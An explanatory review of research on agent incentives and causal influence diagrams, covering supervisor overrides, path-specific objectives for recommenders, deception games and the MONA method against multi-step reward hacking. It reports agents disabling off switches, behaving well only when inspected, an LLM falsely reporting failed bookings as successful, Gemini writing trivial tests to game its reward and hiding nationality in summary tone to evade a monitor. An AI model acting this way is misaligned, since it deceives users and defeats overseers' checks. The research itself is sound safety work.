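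Kumar and colleagues call their environment a unit test, meaning that a method's failure there is cause for concern but its success doesn't show that it is safe. Agents can do their tasks without discovering the blocks, and in several experiments the researchers had to adjust how far away the blocks were, partly because agents otherwise never discovered that they could tamper. A personal assistant would have far more opportunities to tamper, since talking to its user is part of the job. The blocks also carry only one number at a time, so the platform could not readily test the main proposal from the reward tampering paper, current-reward-function optimisation, which requires giving the agent a whole reward function.

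There is no record that decoupled approval was derived from a causal influence diagram. Uesato and his co-authors say they build on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents and on earlier work by Everitt and others on decoupled feedback. They discuss the diagrams as related work and base their proofs on the update rules. The method meets the standard for an experiment on trained systems, but it provides no evidence that the diagrams were used in its design, even though some of the same people worked on both. Farquhar and colleagues claimed that path-specific objectives unify several of these methods, but that analysis also came after the methods were developed.

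### Agents whose actions a supervisor overrides

An agent can also interfere with supervision while its reward stays intact. Suppose a person stops a robot whenever it is about to do something dangerous. The robot might learn to ignore these overrides, or it might learn to avoid the person. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that what the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm.

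They compared four algorithms. Three of them, Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa, estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, they update the estimate for the executed action, using the reward and the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, *virtual Sarsa* uses the one the agent's policy would choose, and *empirical Sarsa* uses the one that occurs after any override. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore learn as if nobody will override them, while empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward, so any effect of an override on that total influences which policies it favours.

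Langlois and Everitt built a three-state environment to show the differences. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, it gets 0 points for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 and 3 points respectively. But when the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

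| Algorithm | Choice | Action in simulation | Attempted action in reality | Reward after its preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy got the highest reward by behaving well under inspection and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa got the lowest because the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may still be preferable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

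The researchers also used two small grids adapted from a set that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone, although some virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies, probably because of unstable training. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random and it struggles to reach its goal. Here the results reversed, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own control of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

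A designer can sometimes get both desired results by changing what the algorithm records. If it records the move the agent intended instead of the random move that followed, drunkenness becomes part of how the environment responds. Q-learning would then learn to avoid drunkenness.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already proved in 2016 that Q-learning ignores certain interruptions. Leike and his co-authors had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores them depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or, like Q-learning, can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy but still ignores overrides.

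Causal influence diagrams can also be used to classify how agents adapt to overrides. Langlois and Everitt give the override rule its own node and ask whether the algorithm has a response incentive on it. An agent can adapt by steering towards states where overrides matter less, as when it disables the off switch, or by shaping its policy to avoid triggering them, as when it behaves well in simulation. Langlois and Everitt use the paths on the diagram to distinguish these strategies, and show that empirical Sarsa can have an incentive for the first but not the second, while the evolution strategy can have both.

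However, the researchers had to work out what each algorithm was optimising before they could draw these diagrams. A diagram of the actual environment has an arrow from the override rule to the agent's actions. The diagram for Q-learning omits this arrow because Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if the arrow did not exist. This follows from the update equations, and Langlois and Everitt describe the diagrams as complementing that formal analysis.

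This counts as experimental use on a very small scale, since the researchers trained agents and found that their behaviour matched the incentive analysis. It is not design use, because no diagram led them to a new training rule. The results could help a designer choose between existing algorithms, but the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only agents that keep a separate estimate for every action in every state and try every combination indefinitely. Overrides can prevent an agent from trying every combination, and if a supervisor always blocks an action, the agent can't learn what that action would have done.

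## What happened when agents were trained on path-specific objectives?

Path-specific objectives, unlike decoupled approval, were derived from causal influence diagrams. Farquhar and colleagues started from the path test for an instrumental control incentive and designed a training objective that removes the unwanted path. In a simulated recommender, training on this objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Another group later tried the method on two very small games about deception. No known published work applies it to a real recommender or a language model.

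### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call state delicate when it is both *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm on purpose). They give several reasons why a state might be subtle. Its values may have no ethical ranking, as with political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. The law may forbid the reward, as it would for a trading system rewarded for moving a share price. If the state is the program that calculates the reward, a penalty for changing the program is unenforceable, because the changed program may no longer apply it. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

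Removing the agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a code repository that requires typed confirmation before deletion is hard to delete by accident, but an intruder could delete it in seconds.

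Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. They also write that stability is a matter of degree, and that an example can prove a state unstable but how to prove one stable is an open problem.

### The objective

Judea Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001. The modeller marks some arrows in a causal graph as permitted and compares a new action with a reference action. The modeller then computes each variable from its causes, using the values they take under the new action if the arrow is permitted and the values they would have taken under the reference action if it is not. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

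A path-specific objective uses this effect as the training target. Let a be the action, ā the default action, Z the delicate state and π the policy that the agent expects to follow later. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the objective is the expected value of

U_{π, a, Z_ā},

which is the return when the agent takes action a but Z has the value it would have had under ā.

In the news example, with the neutral article as the default, the extreme article's score falls to the 1.04 calculated earlier. The neutral article's score stays at 1.14, so the app shows the neutral article instead.

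The default would not have mattered there. If the app scored both articles with the opinions that the extreme article leaves behind, the neutral one would still win, by 1.42 to 1.32. But the default does matter in the earlier example of political and apolitical posts. With the apolitical post as the default, the political post lost by 30 clicks to 50. With the political post as the default, the score is calculated as if 40% of users had already hardened, so the political post wins by 54 to 50 and the recommender keeps showing politics. With either default, the recommender's choice has no effect on the opinions used in its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them.

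Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways of setting the default, and use each in their simulated recommender.

| Default | Value given to the delicate state | Earlier methods that fit | Version in the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would have followed from a trusted policy | Counterfactual rewards, decoupled approval | Preferences after random recommendations |
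| State baseline | What a rule for its natural evolution predicts | None listed | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the initial one | Frozen preference model, current-reward-function optimisation | Initial preferences |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed state requires only a record of that state, and suits things that change little. Whichever baseline the designer uses, the substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path the objective was meant to remove.

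Decoupled approval fits the table a little awkwardly, because its trusted policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time. The scheme also covers a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor for agents that ignore their effects through a chosen channel. *Human Control* (2023) adds causal indifference, under which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions could not affect how likely the instruction is. Sorting the older methods this way showed that each is safe only if the state it protects is stable, an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues say nobody had acknowledged before.

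### The barging experiment

In the smaller of the paper's two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route. The agent can take the long route, try the short one, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
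| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Person stays in the river, reward 0 |

A standard agent pushes the person aside, takes the short route and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses a fixed-state default, so it scores every plan as if the person will not move. Under that assumption, pushing doesn't open the short route, so the agent takes the long one and gets a reward of 1. The designers intend this lower return because the reward function omits something they care about.

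The researchers also made the agent clumsy, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. It sometimes barged by accident, and when the person was already in the river, it took the short way. Its average return rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what a designer would want, since the agent responds to the world as it is without having engineered the change. They checked the result against a corrected reward with an 11-point penalty for barging, on which the clumsy agent averages 0.9 and the standard agent gets −1. (The agent has no action for pulling the person out.)

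A designer who can write down that penalty doesn't need a path-specific objective, as the paper acknowledges. The example is also small enough to solve by hand, so it illustrates the objective but provides little evidence about training.

### The simulated recommender

The larger experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which pointed out that a recommender can raise its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. A system that learns only from immediate clicks gets no training signal from the later benefit of changing its users, so it can't learn to pursue that benefit. But many developers add an outer loop, such as population-based training, in which several networks learn side by side and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. A network whose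 users have become predictable does well in that comparison, so the outer loop can favour changing users even though learning from immediate clicks does not.

Farquhar and colleagues used 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment. Each recommender was a network with one layer of 100 units, trained for 2,000 steps with a round of copying every 10 steps. Users who clicked became more loyal and turned up more often. Users also became slightly more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyal users by serving them well.

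They changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. In the fixed-state version, for instance, this score came from the clicks that a network's recommendations would get if users still had their initial preferences, so a network could no longer raise its score by changing users' preferences.

Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty shifted at about the same rate as before, as the researchers intended. All three versions maintained accuracy, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

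The comparison also included *context swapping*, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It moves each network to a different copy of the environment at every step, so no network stays with the same users long enough to benefit from changing them. Context swapping had worked in their simplest tests but not in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues found that it slowed learning at first, which kept drift low, but later made the networks more accurate and the drift worse.

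Greater accuracy increased the drift because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. A recommender that reliably picks someone's favourite topic therefore strengthens that preference, even without an incentive to do so. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The simulated preferences were unstable, and the method does not protect an unstable state. The researchers could not say how much drift would have been acceptable. They gave no corrected reward for this experiment because they did not know what good behaviour towards user preferences would be.

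This was both design use and experimental use, because the graph analysis supplied the training target and the researchers tested it on trained networks. The networks were tiny, though, and the simulation gave the researchers exact data that no company has on every user's preferences and how recommendations change them.

### Harm without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change opinions can still change them much more than random recommendations do, if the content people already like also changes their opinions. Suppose the extreme article in the news example were more popular, with a 0.75 chance of a click today. Its path-specific score would be 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29, higher than the neutral article's 1.14. The app would show it and 80% of moderate users would become extreme, even though the path-specific objective doesn't reward that change.

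Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this problem in a 2021 online post, *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a delicate variable is statistically related to the utility, an agent may push it systematically in one direction even if it has no incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues accept the point and give a similar example, in which the content that most interests a user also radicalises them. They leave such side effects to future work.

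Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) made a more general criticism in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compared eight objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences can change. One of them judges each step by the preferences the user would have had if the system had done nothing, and they listed path-specific objectives as an example of this approach. They tested it on a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him, and he will hate being a poet. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be one, so an assistant that judges outcomes by those preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

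Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive to influence Derek's preferences. This is consistent with the proof that path-specific objectives remove instrumental control incentives, because the two define incentives differently. An instrumental control incentive exists only if the agent gains *through* the change in preferences, and the assistant gains nothing from Derek's new dislike of poetry. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy changes preferences compared with doing nothing, as happens in Derek's case. Designers who worry about what happens to users, and not only about why, need the broader definition.

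The fixed-state default has a further drawback, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. In another of their examples, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences. An assistant that judges everything by that record will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, the optimal policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy.

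### Why experiments cannot measure the objective

Training on a path-specific objective requires calculating it, which is harder than running an A/B test. A randomised trial can show what some users do after reading the extreme article and what others do after reading the neutral one. But the objective depends on what a user would do after reading the extreme article while holding the opinions the neutral one would have produced, and no such user exists.

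The data can still be enough when the effects take only one step, but usually not when they take several. In an invented example, today's article affects whether a user comes back tomorrow, and coming back hardens the user's opinions by exposing them to more content. Returning users click with probability 0.9 if their opinions have hardened and 0.5 if they have not. In a trial, half of the users shown the default article return, as do half of those shown a new one. The designers want to score the new article as if users' opinions were what they would have been after the default article.

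If the people who return after the new article would also have returned after the default, their opinions count as hardened and the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If they are instead exactly the people who would not have returned after the default, their opinions count as mild and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The trial data are identical in the two cases because each user gets only one article, so a larger trial would not help distinguish them.

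The difficulty comes from the user's return, which affects clicks along both a permitted path and a forbidden one that runs through opinions. The calculation requires the value of this variable under both articles at once for the same person. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when the graph contains a variable of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues note that their general diagram contains one whenever there is more than one time step, because the non-delicate part of the state affects both the reward and the later delicate state.

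A simulator avoids the problem because a programmer can simulate the same user twice with the same random numbers. Without one, the designers must make an assumption that the data cannot confirm, such as that a user's response to one article is statistically independent of their response to the other. Farquhar and colleagues add that weaker assumptions may sometimes give upper and lower bounds.

A bad estimate doesn't restore the incentive, because the substituted opinions still don't depend on what the agent does. But the agent will then serve an imaginary user whose opinions differ from the real user's. The designers also have to draw the correct graph and observe the delicate state at least in part, which is hard when that state is a belief. They must also decide which states are delicate, which the paper calls a complicated ethical decision.

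### Other research on recommenders

Researchers who studied manipulation by recommenders knew of path-specific objectives but took other approaches. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used a causal influence diagram to define the problem. In their terms, a recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected preferences.

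In their simulation, a Q-learning agent made 30 recommendations to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. By design, articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened their views, and this got the agent more clicks later. It tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

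Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train an agent on a path-specific objective, so their results are evidence of the problem but do not test the remedy. They doubted that the fixes for reward tampering would transfer easily to recommenders. Several of those fixes assume that the hidden quantity they protect does not affect what the agent observes next, but a user's opinions affect clicks, which a recommender must observe to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans thought a frozen model of the user's preferences could transfer in principle. But if a user later became interested in politics independently of the recommender, the system would keep recommending from an outdated model, and nobody knew how to separate such natural changes from changes the system caused.

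In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate the natural changes by training a neural network on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They approximated having no recommender with one that picks content at random. They measured unwanted change as the engagement a recommender gets minus the engagement the same items would have got from users whose preferences had shifted naturally. For the extreme article in the news example, this would be 1.32 − 1.04 = 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 from the article's total gives 1.04, which is its path-specific score, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

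On this measure, a reinforcement learning recommender did 35% worse than one that considered only immediate clicks, which did 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. However, all the users were simulated, and the method requires an assumption about how people choose among items given their preferences. Carroll and co-authors mention path-specific objectives as a way to keep a recommender from reasoning about manipulation, but object that such a system can still influence users in systematically bad ways. They want designers to measure the shifts directly.

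### Two games about deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied a path-specific objective to a different problem, deception. In their first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. An ordinary agent learns to defend every time, because a weak defender gets 2 points by bluffing but only 1 by retreating.

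The researchers removed the arrow from the defender's choice to the opponent's during training. Bluffing then gained the agent nothing, so it learned to retreat when weak.

In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on what the number is. The agent gets points when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can get more by misleading the partner. All of its reward depends on what the partner does, so with the arrow removed, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing. It neither deceived nor informed its partner. The researchers' alternative, *shielding*, tests each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Agents trained this way learned the best honest policy in both games.

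Sahbane and colleagues describe these examples as simplistic, with optimal policies that anyone could work out without training. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and their test checks every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large environment. Even so, the second game shows that blocking a whole path has a serious drawback, since it also blocks persuasion, teaching and coordination, which use the same arrow as deception.

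### Language models

An assistant that answers questions is in much the same position as the agent in the second game, because nearly everything useful it does works through the user's beliefs. This may be one reason why nobody seems to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective. Researchers have, however, produced the kind of manipulation that such objectives are meant to prevent. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. When only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with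 the rest.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A path-specific objective might have helped with the bookings. The false report earns a good rating only because the user believes it, so a designer could treat that belief as delicate and score each reply as if the user had received an honest report. Researchers could calculate this score with simulated users. The objective would help much less with the users who wanted encouragement. They wanted it before the model replied, and the good rating came from satisfying that desire, so blocking the path through changed preferences would leave most of the reward in place.

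Some recent training methods for language models use similar mathematics for other purposes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that splits its internal representation of a response into two parts. The model predicts the reward from one part only, and the other is trained to carry no information about the reward. This blocks a path from irrelevant features of the response to its score, not a path through the user. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) separates direct from mediated effects inside the model to reward answers that depend properly on the reasoning before them. *MONA* (2025) is closest in aim to path-specific objectives, but it removes an agent's incentive to control anything beyond the current step instead of singling out a delicate variable.

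## Did the analysis ever shape the training of a language model?

Researchers at Google DeepMind used MONA to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a publicly available language model, on two tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Their paper, *MONA*, came out in January 2025 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It contains two causal influence diagrams and a theorem about control incentives, and its first author, Sebastian Farquhar, had also led the work on path-specific objectives. But the researchers trace the method to older ideas about approval and supervision, and they seem to have added the diagrams afterwards.

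### Hacks that take more than one step

In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake because users rate agreement highly. Multi-step reward hacking takes two or more actions that earn the reward only in combination. For example, a coding agent can write very easy tests and then write code that does no more than pass them.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can recognise the bad behaviour. *MONA* gives the example of a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Top players at first took the program's 37th move for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. The reward in Go is winning, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. If the reward is flawed, overseers may not be able to tell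 whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

MONA is designed to keep the agent from learning any strategy whose individual steps wouldn't make sense to an overseer, so it doesn't rely on anyone detecting bad strategies.

### The two objectives

At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state s_i chooses the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …].

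Here r is the reward and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The expected value covers all rewards up to the end of the episode, so the agent can learn to accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later.

A MONA agent maximises only

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without checking what the action eventually leads to.

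Some invented scores for the coding agent show the difference.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they lead to the higher total. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the overseer's scores for the tests, 0.9 for thorough ones and 0.7 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests. It then trains the agent to write code for whatever tests the agent has. If the overseer had given both sets of tests 0.9, MONA would not have favoured either.

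This takes little extra programming. After recording what the agent did, the researchers cut each episode into one-step episodes, added the approval if the reward didn't already include it, and updated the network as usual.

MONA also avoids the main practical difficulty with path-specific objectives. If the news app from the earlier example treated each day as a step and had no approval term, it would show the neutral article, which gets 0.6 clicks today, rather than the extreme one, which gets 0.5. Nobody would have to estimate what a user would have clicked on with different opinions, or even decide that opinions are delicate. But the app would also ignore every other benefit that arrives tomorrow, such as a satisfied reader coming back, unless an overseer gave it credit for that.

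### The diagrams and the theorem

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's action affects the state, which affects both the current reward and the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every reward is a utility node. MONA's diagram has the same chain of states, but its only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval for the current step. Rewards still arrive at later steps, but the agent does not maximise them when it chooses this action.

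Theorem 3.1 compares the two. Let T be the last step. When an ordinary agent takes action a_i, it has an instrumental control incentive over all the states s_i, …, s_T and all the rewards r_i, …, r_T. A MONA agent has one over s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not over s_{i+1}, …, s_T or r_{i+1}, …, r_T. (In the diagrams s_i is the state that follows the action, whereas in the objectives it is the state in which the agent acts.)

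The proof uses the path test from *Agent Incentives*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from a_i through each later state to that state's reward. In MONA, paths run from a_i through s_i to the immediate reward and the approval, and no later node leads to a utility.

The theorem supports a stronger conclusion about MONA than about the ordinary agent, because a missing path rules out these incentives, while a path in the diagram only makes them possible. But the result for MONA is close to a restatement of the objective. The researchers removed future rewards from what the agent maximises, so no path leads to them. *MONA* calls the proof straightforward.

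The diagram is more useful for showing the incentive that remains. A path still runs from the action through the state to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The diagram does not show how the overseer arrives at the approval, and one of the experiments below failed at that step.

### Writing the tests and then the code

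In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each short Python problem, then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reference tests, which they used to measure how good the code really was. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the prompts told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement during training, though the researchers think it also subtly changed what the model explored.

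Both methods used the same scores. They differed only in whether the score for the code could affect how the model learned to write tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code. By about step 500, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later in training, its code usually returned a constant. The MONA model solved the sorting problem by calling Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA models on their own tests and much lower on the reference tests.

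The MONA models also produced the hack during training, but training did not reinforce it. Daniel Filan, interviewing the co-author David Lindner about the paper, asked why not, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the scoring model slightly favoured thorough tests, despite its instructions. He added that even without this preference, the model being trained would have started out unlikely to write trivial tests, and nothing would have pushed it towards them. The team never ran a version that scored correctness alone. Lindner defended the scoring model as a reasonable substitute for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but would find ten identical ones odd.

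His answer bears on how widely the result applies. MONA worked here because preparing the hack looked no better to the overseer than honest work, and probably looked slightly worse. An overseer who liked short, simple tests could have taught the MONA model to write trivial ones.

### Loan decisions

The second language-model experiment was about hidden reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and summarised the relevant facts, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a frozen copy of the model monitored the summaries and penalised anything that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

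They built the data so that the model could score higher by using nationality. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore predicted the final label 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model got 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

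Over five runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that limit, and MONA scored close to it. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 for both, out of a maximum of 1. To check where the extra points came from, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant. The researchers believe this was the first demonstration of such hidden encoding in a language model under standard reinforcement learning.

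In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. These results are therefore good evidence that optimising for a final outcome can produce hidden encoding, but weaker evidence that the model learned to hide nationality because of the monitor.

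The approval signal contributed little here either. It penalised mentions of nationality but didn't reward useful summaries. Lindner told Filan that the team had expected to need such a reward and was surprised that MONA did well without it. The applications were short enough for the model to repeat nearly everything relevant. He also suspected that stronger training might let a MONA model pick up on accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, because using them would raise its score in the second step.

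In a further test, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, which then made the decisions. Early in ordinary training, this copy did almost as well as the model in training, so the summaries worked by exploiting habits that both models shared. Later, the model in training did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write and read its own signals. Only this later behaviour clearly required the two steps to work together.

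### Blocking the camera

Two-step language-model episodes cannot show what happens between fully myopic training and ordinary reinforcement learning, so the researchers used a small grid, based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 point for every box, so it can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes in and score 2 points.

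Most of these experiments used a four-by-four grid, two boxes and a limit of 50 steps. To produce the approval, the researchers solved the task with a corrected reward that penalised extra boxes, and calculated how well the resulting policy would do from each state. That policy never pushes in a second box, so blocking the camera doesn't help it and earns the agent no extra approval. As in the barging experiment, a designer with the corrected reward could simply train on it, but the researchers wanted to vary the approval in a controlled way.

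The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Adding random noise to the approval made short-horizon agents fail at the task. A somewhat longer horizon made up for the noise, and within a certain range, for which Lindner gave five to fifteen steps as a rough example, the agent still did the task without hacking. He told Filan that noise increases how far the agent must look ahead to do better than its overseer, but hardly changes how far ahead the hack lies.

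Lindner acknowledged that random noise is a mild kind of error. An overseer consistently biased towards actions that happen to set up a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiments did not include one. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

Other variations gave the expected results. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. When the researchers started a neural network from a policy that always hacked, MONA training removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the hack.

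Looking further ahead does not always improve results. *MONA* includes a counterexample in which the agent chooses once between two paths. The rewards along one path are 1, −10 and 100, and those along the other are −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the better path by luck. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the worse one, ending with −91 instead of 91. Examples like this kept the researchers from proving that a shorter horizon rules out a given class of hacks, because a myopic agent can still carry one out by accident.

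### Approval from a frozen model

In the loan task, the model's decisions depended on nationality again when approval came from testing its actions, though this might seem more reliable than having an overseer just think about them. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it quickly learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

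A diagram of this version would have another path, from the summary through the frozen copy's decision to the approval. Theorem 3.1 still holds, because the frozen copy's decision isn't one of the agent's own later states, but it gives no protection. The theorem is useful only to the extent that approval doesn't carry information about outcomes back to the agent.

*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe.

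| How the overseer decides whether to approve | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | The overseer rejects good actions that they couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer misjudges an action |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster foresees the high reward from a hack and doesn't mention the hack |
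| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that also works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning allows |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The frozen copy in the loan task resembles the fourth option.

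### What MONA cannot fix

MONA does not discourage single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed each test input and returned the expected answer, which takes only one step. The length penalty discouraged this. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch and less harmful, provided each step is small enough. Lindner advised using the longest step in which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that nobody could undo.

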